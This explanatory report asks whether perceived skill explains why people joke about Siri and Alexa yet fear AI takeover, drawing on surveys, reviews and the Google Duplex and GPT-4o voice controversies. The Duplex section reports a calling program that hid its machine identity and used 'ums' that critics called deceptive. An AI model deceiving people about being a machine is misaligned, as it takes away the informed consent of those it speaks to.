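# Fear of AI takeover and the reception of voice assistants: how perceived skill shapes public concern

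## What is being compared, and what would perceived skill explain?

Voice assistants, such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, are programs that answer spoken requests. Generative models, such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The public jokes about voice assistants, yet many people tell pollsters that AI could one day take control or even end humanity. One explanation for the difference is perceived skill, which is what a person believes, rightly or wrongly, that an AI system can do. If people fear AI only as far as it seems capable, a program that sets timers and mishears names should worry hardly anyone, while one that writes essays and paints portraits should worry many.

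Jokes about machine rule are older than today's generative models. On 16 February 2011, Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lost to Watson, a question-answering computer from IBM (Markoff, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, 2011). He wrote on his screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords," borrowing a line from *The Simpsons*. The final scores were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for the third player, Brad Rutter (Maerz, *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’*, 2011).

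Less than eight months later, on 4 October, Apple (2011) announced the iPhone 4S with Siri, which could make calls, send messages, set reminders and find directions. The phone went on sale on 14 October with Siri still in beta. One of Apple's examples of Siri's intelligence was the question "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?", which Siri would treat as a request for a weather forecast.

Jennings's joke about overlords is weak evidence of fear, since he was quoting a cartoon and being a good loser. Still, he made it about a machine that had just beaten him at the thing he did best. Polls and experiments can test whether that kind of skill makes people really worry about machines taking over, once it is clear what the machines do and what the worries are.

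### How a classic voice assistant works

The classic voice assistant is the design companies sold before they began rebuilding their products on generative models. It handles a request in four steps.

The first is the wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Siri" that starts the program. In 2011 Siri had no wake word, and the owner pressed a button instead. The phrase came with the iPhone 6. According to Apple's engineers, a very small neural network runs all the time on a low-power chip. It takes in about a fifth of a second of sound at a time, estimates how likely each of some twenty speech sounds is, and adds up a score for how well the sequence fits the phrase. If the score passes a threshold, a larger network checks the sound again. The audio then goes to Apple's servers, where the main speech recogniser can still cancel the request, for instance if the speaker actually said "Hey Seriously".

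Next, speech recognition turns the sound into text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes a recogniser for Alexa that combines a grammar for the task at hand with a general statistical model of which words tend to follow which. So even the old assistants contained a modest language model. They used it to work out what the user had said, and other software chose the reply.

The third step matches the text to an intent, an action on a fixed list. Amazon lets outside developers write add-on programs for Alexa, which it calls "skills" (unrelated to perceived skill), and each developer lists the intents for their own program. In an example from Amazon's guide for developers, *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, a user asks for a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday. Alexa's software matches the sentence to an intent named PlanMyTrip and fills three slots with the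 departure city, the destination and the date. Amazon allows at most 250 intents per program.

Users can word their requests fairly freely, but only for the actions on the list. Kumar and colleagues explained that one part of the matching software guarantees recognition of every sample sentence the developer supplied, while a statistical part extends the match to sentences the developer did not anticipate. By November 2017, developers had built over 25,000 add-on programs, but each had its own list, and a user who had opened one could not reach Alexa's other functions until it closed.

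Finally, the developer's program receives the intent and the slot values, looks up or computes what it needs, and sends back text for Alexa to read aloud. The developer can also script follow-up questions. If someone asks for a cab without naming a destination, the software plays the question written for that empty slot.

A request that fits no intent gets a stock apology. In 2018 Amazon gave developers a "fallback" intent for such requests. In Amazon's sample wording, a program about space says it "can't help you with that" and then suggests something it can do. Amazon told developers that they would not receive the customer's words, so the apology could not refer to the request.

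Less is publicly known about how Siri works internally. John Burkey, an engineer Apple assigned to improve it in 2014, described a cumbersome design built around a single database. According to Firstpost, the database held a gigantic list of words, and new features took a long time to add.

### How a generative model differs

The New York Times, in a 2023 article that MacStories quoted, called Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and-control systems" and contrasted them with chatbots, which run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text. Its basic training task is to estimate how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a given stretch of text. To write an answer, the software picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.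 After the basic training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it over many steps, each guided by the wording of the request.

Neither procedure checks requests against a list of permitted ones, so the calculation produces a next word or a picture whatever the user types. Generative models therefore answer almost any request, though developers train them to refuse some.

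Classic voice assistants and generative models fail in different ways. When someone asks Alexa for something it can't do, they learn within seconds that the request has failed. A chatbot asked about the life of a minor poet may produce three fluent paragraphs with an invented birthplace, and only a reader who knows the poet will notice. Errors in generated pictures, such as a hand with six fingers, are easier to spot, but even a botched picture is plainly an attempt at what the user wanted. It seems likely that users notice a classic assistant's limits but miss some of a generative model's, so that perceived skill differs between the two by more than a list of their abilities would suggest.

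The two products have recently begun to become less distinct. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), a statement of 8 June, presented Siri AI as "an entirely new version of Siri". The release date was 14 September, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), and Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the software behind it. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* described an English beta version that users must opt into and that, unlike the old Siri, can hold a conversation. Almost all research and polling on reactions to Siri concerns the old version. Apple has withheld the new one from iPhones in the European Union over a dispute about competition rules, so two versions with very different abilities now share the Siri name. Pollsters could usefully compare reactions to them, though the opt-in and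 the differences between countries would make the results harder to interpret.

### Ability, belief and expectation

A person who laughs at Siri does not contradict themselves by telling a pollster that AI could end humanity. They are laughing at one current product, while their answer to the pollster may be about other products or machines that do not yet exist. It is easy to confuse what a system can do, what people believe it can do, and what they expect future systems to do.

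A system's actual skill, people's perception of that skill, and their expectations of what it will do in the future can change separately. In an essay for Slate, Jennings wrote that he had expected Watson's tricks to be shallow. Then IBM's programmers explained how it picked out the key words in a clue, searched 15 terabytes of data for associations, checked the best candidates against the context, and buzzed only when its confidence was high enough. That sounded to him just like his own method, and he felt uneasy. The briefing had raised his opinion of Watson's skill without changing the system itself. Yet he still treated a takeover as distant, joking that Watson would become sentient and find the nuclear launch codes, which he figured was "years away".

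Siri's reputation also changed, but for the worse. Fortune (2024) called it "positively antiquated" nearly 13 years after its launch. The article explained that Siri had always relied on machine learning, but generative AI had led people to expect far more since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A product's reputation can therefore fall even if its abilities stay the same or improve.

A benchmark score therefore cannot stand in for perceived skill, and a survey question about extinction mostly measures expectations about future AI. Perceived skill and expectations may well be linked, since someone impressed by a current chatbot will probably expect more of future ones. But expectations can also come from films. Jennings mentioned Hollywood's machines, which "inevitably run amok", and a person who has seen enough of those films may fear future AI without having any opinion about current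 systems.

### Five kinds of worry

"Worry about AI" is also several things, and they depend on skill to different degrees.

People can worry about privacy without thinking a voice assistant is very skilled. A microphone in the kitchen can trouble them however limited its software is, and poor software can make matters worse, because a detector that activates at the wrong moment records speech that nobody meant to send. Good engineering does not remove the worry either. Kumar and colleagues mentioned that Amazon regularly used human transcriptions of customers' requests to train its speech recogniser.

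Worry about jobs depends directly on skill, because an employer replaces a worker only with something that can do the work. Jennings wrote that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers put out of work by the new "thinking" machines, and he did not expect to be the last. IBM hoped to sell Watson's technology to hospitals and call centres.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI, for instance to fake a video or clone a voice. It requires convincing output, but no will or purpose in the machine. AI takeover is a future in which AI systems hold control instead of people, which is what "AI overlords" means when the speaker is serious. Skill at a task is not enough for a takeover, since Watson beat human champions at a quiz show but had no means of governing anyone. A person who fears takeover must also believe that machines will act on their own and that people will fail to stop them.

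People often mention human extinction together with AI takeover, but neither implies the other. Machines could take control and leave people alive, or somebody could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, with no machine in charge. A poll on extinction is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear takeover, and people answering a single question about whether AI is "concerning" may have any of the five in mind.

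### The skill hypothesis and its predictions

The skill hypothesis is that people worry more about AI the more capable they believe it is. The reasoning is that a more capable system can replace more workers, do more damage in the wrong hands, and be harder for its owners to stop. But the hypothesis could easily be false, because skill also removes reasons for worry. A better wake-word detector makes fewer accidental recordings, and a better diagnostic program misses fewer tumours. The hypothesis holds only if the fear caused by added power outweighs the reassurance of added reliability.

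The perceived-skill hypothesis makes four predictions. The first is that people should worry more about more impressive systems, so generative models should worry them more than Siri or Alexa. The prediction fails if the same people, asked the same question about both, are as worried about the assistant. The question has to name the worry. On privacy, people may well worry more about a speaker that listens in the bedroom than about an image generator, which would count against a general version of the hypothesis but not against a narrower version about jobs or takeover. Even a clear result in favour would prove little by itself, since the products also differ in price, publicity, human likeness and much else.

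Worry should also rise as systems improve. If concern stayed flat or fell through years of rapid progress, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, but only if people had noticed the progress. Otherwise, their perception of the systems' skill would not have changed, and the hypothesis would not have been tested. If concern began rising well before the public had seen any better systems, that would suggest another cause, such as news coverage.

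If perceived skill drives concern, people who rate AI as more capable should, at any given time, worry more than people who rate it as less capable. No correlation, or a negative one, would count against the hypothesis, but enthusiasts tend to rate AI highly because they like it, which could hide a real effect of perceived skill. Fear may also lead people to credit AI with great powers, which could produce a positive correlation even if perceived skill doesn't cause worry.

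An experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers randomly assign people to see a more or less capable system, or to read that a system is good or bad at something, and then measure worry in both groups. If the hypothesis is right, raising perceived skill should raise worry. If participants rate the system as more capable but are no more worried, or are less worried, that is strong evidence against it. If their ratings do not change, the experiment has not tested the hypothesis. Researchers also have to avoid changing anything besides perceived skill. If a description of a more capable system also makes it sound more human or more independent, they cannot tell which change affected worry.

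The size of the effect matters too. An experiment might find that perceived skill reliably raises worry, but only slightly. The hypothesis would then be true, but most of the difference between laughing at Siri and fearing extinction would still need another explanation.

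## How did the public receive Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant?

Most people with a voice assistant on their phone have tried it, and many still use it for alarms, reminders and the weather. They complain mainly about requests that go wrong and worry mainly about what the companies record.

### Widely tried, lightly used

Siri came with the iPhone, so owners did not have to seek it out. By the mid-2010s, 98% of iPhone owners in one survey had used it, but only 30% used it regularly. Amazon instead put Alexa in a loudspeaker for the home, the Echo, in 2014. In 2020 University of Delaware researchers found that almost half of Americans used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa. PYMNTS (2024), a publisher of business news and consumer research, put the share at 60% after surveying 2,721 US consumers in June 2024.

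The figures are not directly comparable, because the surveyors asked different questions of different samples, but they do show how common voice assistants were. In that same month, a year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT, only 34% of the consumers PYMNTS surveyed had used generative AI in the previous 90 days. For much of the public, a voice assistant was probably the first talking AI product they used, and for some it was still the only one.

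People could use voice assistants often and still use them for simple things. For *Users' perceptions of voice assistants (VAs)*, Bilal and Huang (2025) surveyed 150 American students who talked to their assistants nearly 15 times a week on average. Asked about their most satisfying experiences, one student mentioned reminders that Siri had set for the correct date and time. Another liked getting answers about actors while watching television, and a third had told a Google speaker it was their birthday and heard it sing.

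Jokes about voice assistants were mostly about their failures. Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026) described the old Siri as the centre of "a running tech joke", in which it answered a basic question with "Here's what I found on the web."

### What users expected and what they got

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, studied what kept people using voice assistants and what put them off. Both worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft had its own assistant, Cortana. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they interviewed 14 people by telephone or Skype for 19 to 49 minutes each. They recruited through email and social media, and accepted only people who had used an assistant regularly for at least a month. Nine were men and five were women, and twelve were British. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now, the forerunner of Google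 Assistant (two of them used both), one used Cortana, and none used Alexa. The researchers sorted the responses into themes and kept recruiting until new interviews stopped adding any.

Thirteen of the 14 users had started by playing with the assistant. They hunted for jokes that programmers had hidden in it, or let their children ask it silly questions. One man's happiest memory of Siri was of asking it what the fox said and getting a line from the pop song. After that, most people settled into checking the weather and setting reminders, often while cycling, driving or looking after children. They would begin with an ordinary sentence, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, which is nearly the question Apple had used to advertise Siri. When that failed, they dropped words, slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation and even changed their accents until something worked.

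Luger and Sellen found that most participants had made up their minds about Siri after it failed at an important task between two and six times. One woman gave it the benefit of the doubt for a while, then decided "you're always going to be rubbish". A PhD student tried several times to book cinema tickets and never asked again. Phone calls were the task participants most often refused to hand over, because the assistant might ring someone they had not spoken to for years. Participants often used the word "trust", by which they meant trust that the program would get the task right.

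People who knew less about technology expected more at the start and ended up more frustrated. They were also more likely to blame themselves when a request failed, and to call Siri "he" or "she". A data analyst forgave his assistant's mistakes because he knew how hard speech recognition was. Even users who thought their assistant was failing sometimes credited it with sarcasm or a sense of humour. One woman thanked Siri sarcastically and swore that it had answered in the same tone. Luger and Sellen suspected that the scripted jokes partly caused this, because they implied a social understanding that the software lacked. Google Now had less of a personality. Its users treated it as a way to search by voice and had a more accurate idea of what it could do.

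In these interviews, perceived skill started high and fell. If high perceived skill were enough to cause fear, the least technical users should have been uneasy in their first weeks. Luger and Sellen asked about emotions, and the interviewees described amusement, excitement, frustration, embarrassment and feeling stupid. This is only weak evidence against the skill hypothesis, because the study was not about fear of AI and its 14 participants had all kept using an assistant for at least a month. Anyone who found Siri alarming could have switched it off before then and so not qualified for an interview.

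### Trust in assistants after ChatGPT

Disappointment also shows up in larger samples. In March 2023, 73% of the consumers PYMNTS surveyed thought voice assistants would one day be as smart and reliable as humans, but by June 2024 only 60% did. The share who would trust a humanlike assistant to call for help after a car accident fell from 50% to 43%. Among baby boomers and older people, the share who would trust one to tell the family that an appointment was running late and someone else needed to collect the children fell from 33% to 26%.

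PYMNTS suggested that people had lost patience because they saw little improvement. The fall could also reflect comparison with ChatGPT, which made Siri look dated. The share of consumers who thought generative AI useful for finding information held steady over the same period, at 62% in 2023 and 63% in 2024.

The 73% and 60% figures also measure expectations more than trust. Someone who stops believing that Alexa will ever match a human may be disappointed, relieved or indifferent. If the skill hypothesis is right, relief should have been fairly common, but the figures cannot show whether it was.

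Some users had a high opinion of voice assistants. When Bilal and Huang surveyed their students between November 2021 and April 2022, more than two-thirds expressed high trust in the accuracy of what their assistants told them. More than half rated their assistant's intelligence as above average, and fewer than one in ten rated it below average. The students were 19 years old on average, took part for course credit, and answered before ChatGPT was released. Only 150 of the 632 responses were valid. The survey also let students decide what "average" intelligence meant, so a high rating might only mean that Siri seemed intelligent by the standards of a phone.

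When describing their most dissatisfying experience, 36% of the same students said an assistant had carried out a request wrongly, 25% said it had misunderstood a request and 20% said it had given an irrelevant answer. One had asked an assistant to call a brother named Josh, and it called a friend named John. People can evidently notice an assistant's silly mistakes and still think it fairly intelligent, so the jokes about Siri are a poor guide to how skilled people think it is.

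Perceived skill can also depend on traits that have little to do with skill, such as accent. Bilal and Huang described an experiment by Pycha and Zellou (2024) in which 139 native speakers of American English found recorded statements more credible in a British accent than in an American one.

### Recording and surveillance

For *Artificial Interactions*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Guy (2022) surveyed volunteers online about the ethics of voice assistants. Respondents were most often highly concerned about manipulation by companies, surveillance, a lack of transparency, and political manipulation or polarisation. Guy warned against generalising from these volunteers to the public, and people who choose to answer such a survey are probably more worried than most. Still, it is informative that they worried so much about the companies behind the assistants, whose power over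 users does not depend on the assistant being clever.

Part of the difficulty, as Guy explained, is that owners cannot check what happens to their data. Amazon insists that its speakers record nothing until they detect the wake word, but most of the available information about such matters comes from the companies themselves. Owners can tell Alexa to delete everything they have ever said to it, though they first have to find out that the option exists.

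A student in Bilal and Huang's survey wrote that at about three in the morning, with nobody talking, a Google device in another room suddenly announced some cookie recipes. The student found this "very creepy". The device had probably mistaken some other sound for its wake word and started listening, in which case the student's unease came from the device's lack of skill.

### What Americans thought in June 2018

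Researchers rarely ask the same people about both Siri and far more capable AI, but Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did so in a survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. According to the survey's *Executive summary*, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. A month earlier, Google had demonstrated Duplex, a program that made telephone calls in a human-sounding voice.

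One possible reason why people laugh at Siri and fear AI is that they do not think of Siri as AI. Zhang and Dafoe's results count against this. They gave a list of ten technologies to a random quarter of the sample, 493 people, and asked which ones used AI. The list is in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, along with the weighted answers:

| Technology | Share who thought it used AI |
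|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants (Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa) | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% |
| Industrial robots | 40% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% |
| Google Search | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% |

All ten used AI or machine learning. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* offers several explanations for the low figures, including inattentive respondents and the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. That effect seems to have been weaker for assistants than for search engines and translation software. Perhaps a program that talks is easier to recognise as AI than one that sorts a list of films.

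Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% of respondents expected such machines to be harmful to humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose the worst option, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. About 26% expected the machines to do more good than harm, and 18% did not know. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

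Few people considered AI an urgent danger. Each respondent judged five risks from a list of 15, and 573 rated how likely AI was to have harmful consequences within ten years. Only 28% of them put the chance at 60% or more, whereas 61% of those asked about large-scale cyber attacks did. When Zhang and Dafoe had people rate the likelihood and importance of 13 problems that AI might cause, surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties ranked first and data privacy ranked fourth.

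In June 2018 most Americans recognised Siri as AI, and a third expected much more advanced AI to do harm. The survey does not show that the same people were comfortable with Siri and wary of advanced AI, because its questions did not cover how people felt about assistants. Nor do these percentages prove that any of the people who recognised assistants as AI also expected harm. When shown a list, 37% did not pick virtual assistants as a use of AI, so all of the 34% who expected harm could in principle have been among them, though this is very unlikely. Zhang and Dafoe have published their data, so anyone could check the overlap for the 493 people who saw the list.

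The survey's questions about developing AI test the skill hypothesis better. 41% of respondents supported developing AI as it existed at the time, and 22% opposed it. For high-level machine intelligence, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower. The change is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is small for such a large increase in skill, from spam filters to machines that outperform the typical person at nearly everything. The change may also have another cause. Before the first question, respondents read a list of five current uses of AI, which might include diagnosing diseases or translating languages, and this may have made them more favourable.

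People who used voice assistants were, if anything, more favourable to AI in general. In the 2020 University of Delaware survey, 63% of users supported developing AI, compared with 51% of non-users. Support for public funding of AI research was 46% among users and 37% among non-users. The university's announcement contrasted "kindler, gentler" assistants such as Siri with HAL and Skynet, two film computers that turn on people. Using Alexa may have reassured some of its owners, but people who already liked technology were more likely to buy a smart speaker, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

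### The rebuilt assistants

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on generative models. Wirth (2026) recalled in *We Tried The New Siri Beta* that Apple had promised a much smarter Siri in 2024. Apple did not unveil the new version until June 2026.

The first reviews of the new Siri were mostly favourable. Wirth wrote in June that it seemed to be finally catching up with what Apple had promised. After using it for a month, Christoffel (2026) published *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, thought it would probably be a "massive success". Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, was less enthusiastic, calling it "practical but plain" in the headline. The Financial Express reviewer used Siri in place of Google's Gemini for a few days and decided that Siri had "finally grown up".

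Some reviewers tested the new Siri on the kinds of requests the old version had failed. In Luger and Sellen's interviews, the PhD student had complained that if he asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". The reviewer in Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time, and then told it to turn those on too. Siri handled all three requests. But according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026), the first test version still misunderstood some non-American accents and would not answer questions about a user's activity, even though it had access to the Health app.

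The Techlicious reviewer expected a Siri based on a large language model to make things up, but never caught it doing so and came to trust it more than expected. Yet when the reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called, Siri replied that there was no record of any call, although that person had called several times in recent weeks. The reviewer attributed this to a shallow memory, but the answer was also false, and the reviewer noticed only because they remembered the calls.

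These reviewers saw a more capable Siri mainly as a better product, and their worries were about accuracy and privacy. The privacy worries may well grow as Siri improves, because it has to search the owner's messages and email to answer a question about a hotel booking, and Techlicious noted that the hardest questions may go to Google's Gemini. The skill hypothesis could therefore be right about privacy even if a better Siri makes nobody more afraid of AI takeover. The reviews cannot settle this, because their writers test gadgets for a living and were judging a product. News Anyway also pointed out that people who try unfinished software tolerate faults that ordinary customers will not.

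## What happened when a talking machine seemed skilled?

Google Duplex and the voice of OpenAI's GPT-4o are a closer test of the skill hypothesis than a comparison of Siri with an image generator. Like Siri, both were talking machines, but they sounded far more capable, and each caused an outcry within about a week of its first demonstration.

### The Duplex calls

On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of two phone calls. In one, a female voice booked a haircut, and in the other, a male voice called a restaurant about a table. Both voices came from Duplex, a program that Google planned to add to Google Assistant. According to South Carolina Public Radio's *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real* (2018), neither voice identified itself as a machine. Luger and Sellen's interviewees had refused to hand over phone calls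 to an assistant more often than any other task.

Duplex recovered from two problems during the restaurant call. According to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018), Duplex asked for a table on Wednesday the 7th and corrected the hostess when she thought it wanted a table for seven. When she explained that the restaurant took reservations only for five or more people, Duplex asked how long the wait usually was. She said a party of four could simply turn up, and Duplex replied, "Oooh, I gotcha."

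Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* how the program worked. Google had trained a neural network on anonymised phone conversations. The network took in the text from a speech recogniser, features of the sound, the conversation so far, and details such as the service the customer wanted. The software used these to produce a text reply, which a speech synthesiser read aloud. When the other person said something simple, such as "hello?", Duplex could respond in under a tenth of a second by using a rougher method instead of waiting for the network. It could handle only a few kinds of call and passed a call to a human operator when it detected that it could not finish the job.

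Google's engineers deliberately added "ums" to Duplex, partly to cover pauses while the software was processing. People in the company's user studies found conversations that included them more familiar and natural. The "ums" made Duplex sound more human, and perhaps cleverer, but didn't improve its understanding.

### What the critics objected to

Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reported that the developers in the hall cheered. The word "horrifying" came from Zeynep Tufekci, a professor who studies the social effects of technology. She objected that Duplex pretended to be human and used its "ummm" to deceive the person on the line. Anil Dash, an entrepreneur and writer, said that such calls failed the test of informed consent. CNNMoney's *Google's controversial AI voice assistant won't hide its identity* (2018) quoted the web designer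 Ethan Marcotte, who wrote that Google had designed the technology "to deceive humans".

Other people worried about what might come next. The Takeout's *Google's Human-Sounding, Reservation-Making Robots Are Sometimes Just Humans* (2018) imagined programs copying people's voices, calling their banks and moving their money to the Cayman Islands. Bloomberg News linked the reaction to existing unease about technology companies' power over data and about automation's effects on privacy and work. The reporter in the BBC's *Would you hang up on Google's AI?* felt "a hint of terror" at the advance of AI and ended by imagining a salon's AI talking to a customer's AI: "Booking appointments. Planning. Plotting. Waiting."

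The same reporter doubted that Duplex was as good as it sounded, since Google had played recordings and Google Assistant often stumbled over basic requests. The news website Axios questioned whether the recordings were genuine. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* recounted that Axios called two dozen salons and restaurants, and everyone who answered gave the name of the business right away, which nobody in Google's recordings had done.

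The Scientific American column *Google’s Duplex AI Scares Some People, but I Can’t Wait for It* called the fear of scammers overblown because Duplex could call restaurants and hair salons but not dentists or voters. That reasoning follows the skill hypothesis, but it does not answer Tufekci or Dash, because a program that can only book haircuts can still deceive a receptionist.

### After Google promised disclosure

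Two days after the demonstration, Google promised that Duplex would have "disclosure built-in". Scott Huffman, a Google Assistant executive, explained in KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?* that he did not want an obviously robotic voice because restaurants had been more likely to hang up on one. Google kept the human-sounding voice and added an introduction. When the company let reporters play restaurant staff, KQED's reporter heard "I'm Google's automated booking service" and a warning that it would record the call. Duplex mostly coped with the reporters, according to Fortune (2018), but a human operator had to take over when one from Wired asked about allergies and a high chair.

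The introduction removed much of the deception but left the skill unchanged, so reactions to it help to show whether deception or skill had disturbed people. In May 2019, New York Times reporters tried Duplex on more than a dozen restaurants for *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), and warned those where they managed to book a table. Jin Park, the manager of a Korean restaurant, asked the program whether there would be any children. It replied that it was booking for a client and was not too sure. Park said that "everything was perfect". At a Thai restaurant, the caller was a human call-centre worker with an Irish accent, and the waiter, Jimmy Tran, found his voice "perfectly human".

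Neither man seems to have been alarmed, but both knew about the test and were talking to a journalist. Some restaurant staff were less comfortable. Futurism's *It was so weird when it called, I immediately hung up*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, quoted a server in Alabama who was "spooked at how natural and human the machine sounds". Others ignored the calls because they took them for spam. The server's reaction suggests that a human-sounding machine can disturb people even when its maker has promised not to hide what it is. However, someone who hangs up immediately may not have heard the introduction.

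The New York Times also found that Duplex relied heavily on people. Human callers made three of its four successful bookings. Google told the newspaper that about 25% of calls started with a human and that a human stepped in during about 15% of the rest. By those figures, software handled roughly 64% of calls from start to finish (85% of 75%).

The newspaper's reporters worried that the mixture of humans and software would make it harder to tell real from fake, so perceived skill was not the whole problem. Tran could not have known from the voice alone whether he was talking to a person, and the news that Duplex was less capable than advertised did not change that.

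Duplex later improved. During the pandemic, Google reported in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* that 99% of Duplex's calls were entirely automated, and that it had completed more than a million bookings and always identified itself. Polling restaurant staff before and after the improvement would have tested the skill hypothesis well, because the voice and the task stayed much the same while the software took over more of the work.

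In July 2025, Stein (2025) announced a successor in *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*. Google's search engine could now ring local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to ask about prices and appointments. Google offered this to all its search users in the United States, and each call began with an announcement that it was automated. Thubron, in *Hate calling businesses?*, recalled the Duplex backlash but expected businesses to object for a more ordinary reason, that they might get many enquiries and few bookings. He also regretted the loss of human contact. One journalist's article is weak evidence of how the public felt, but his complaints would also apply to a fairly unskilled machine.

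### The voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT that could talk and laugh (Android Authority, *'Shocked and angered': Scarlett Johansson slams OpenAI over ChatGPT voice*, 2024). Many listeners thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played the AI assistant Samantha in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her".

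On 20 May OpenAI said it would pause Sky, and hours later Johansson issued a statement. Gerut (2024) reported in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* that her lawyer had contacted Altman before the company withdrew the voice. Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. According to Information Age, she said he approached her agent again two days before the launch, but OpenAI released the system before they could talk. She said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" when she heard the demonstration.

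OpenAI replied that Sky was not an imitation. Marie Claire's *Scarlett Johansson Is "Shocked, Angered" Over ChatGPT Voice* quoted a company statement that the voice belonged to another professional actress, who had used her own natural way of speaking. Altman added, according to Quartz, that OpenAI had cast this actress before it contacted Johansson. Both sides therefore accepted that the recordings were not Johansson's, but disagreed about whether OpenAI had wanted a voice like hers.

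Johansson objected that a company had put a voice like hers into a product after she had refused. Critics had complained that Duplex tricked people into thinking they were talking to a person, but ChatGPT's users had not been tricked in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) treated the dispute as the latest of many between artists and AI companies. The voice's quality did matter, because a crude synthetic voice would hardly have fooled her closest friends, as she said this one did. But OpenAI responded by pausing one of five voices, which left GPT-4o as capable as before. This suggests that the dispute was not driven by fear of what the model could do.

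Altman had expected a human voice to have the opposite effect. In a statement printed in W Magazine's *Why Scarlett Johansson Was “Shocked and Angered” by OpenAI’s Latest Voice Feature*, Johansson recalled that he thought her voice would be "comforting to people". He may have been right about some users. The press mostly covered Johansson's grievance, so its coverage is a poor guide to how ordinary people felt talking to the new model.

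### A survey without a scandal

The uproar over Duplex and Sky came from people who chose to speak up. In *Public opinion on types of voice systems for older adults*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 500 American adults, recruited through YouGov to match the population. Each participant read one of four short comic-style scenes, assigned at random, in which an older man talked to a voice assistant that either helped him keep track of his medicines or kept him company. The researchers also described the assistant either as rule-based, so that it followed a script and retrieved an existing poem for him, or as based on machine learning, so that it composed its own poem.

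Participants wrote down their thoughts, then rated the assistant from 1 to 7 on six statements about whether they trusted it, whether other people would approve of it, and whether it would be good for older people. The type of system did not significantly affect any of these ratings, but it did affect the written comments. The odds of a more favourable comment were 1.84 times as high for the machine-learning assistant (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 3.00). On the usual reading of the researchers' statistical model, that figure applies to the medicine scenes and the figure for the companionship scenes works out at about 1.3, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

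The comments help explain the preference. Twenty-three people thought that older adults would struggle to learn the rule-based assistant's commands, and ten complained that it could only follow a script. People make similar complaints about Siri. Two people, however, liked the rules because they would stop the assistant from doing harm. The machine-learning version drew fewer concerns overall, 19 compared with 35 for the rule-based one. Eight people worried about how it collected and learned from data, and one worried that it might persuade an older person to do something unsafe. The researchers classed only two people's comments as technophobic. One of the two found it "a little unnerving that it composed its own poem" and mentioned *The Matrix* and computers outgrowing people.

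The skill hypothesis describes a few participants well, but the more advanced assistant was slightly more welcome overall. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis. Qu and colleagues did not ask how capable the assistant seemed, so they could not confirm that the descriptions changed perceived skill. The closest item, on whether participants would trust the assistant not to fail, was part of the trust measure, which did not differ between the two systems. The survey also did not ask about jobs or AI takeover, and a drawing of an old man hearing a poem is unlikely to frighten people as much as a convincing phone call.

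The assistant's purpose mattered a little more. Participants rated help with medicines above companionship on approval (4.6 against 4.3), trust (3.7 against 3.4) and benefit to older people (4.3 against 4.0). These differences are small, accounting for between 1% and 2% of the variation in each rating, and the one for trust is not statistically significant after a standard correction for running three tests. Still, participants were cooler towards the companion role whichever kind of software the assistant used.

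### Deception, likeness and power

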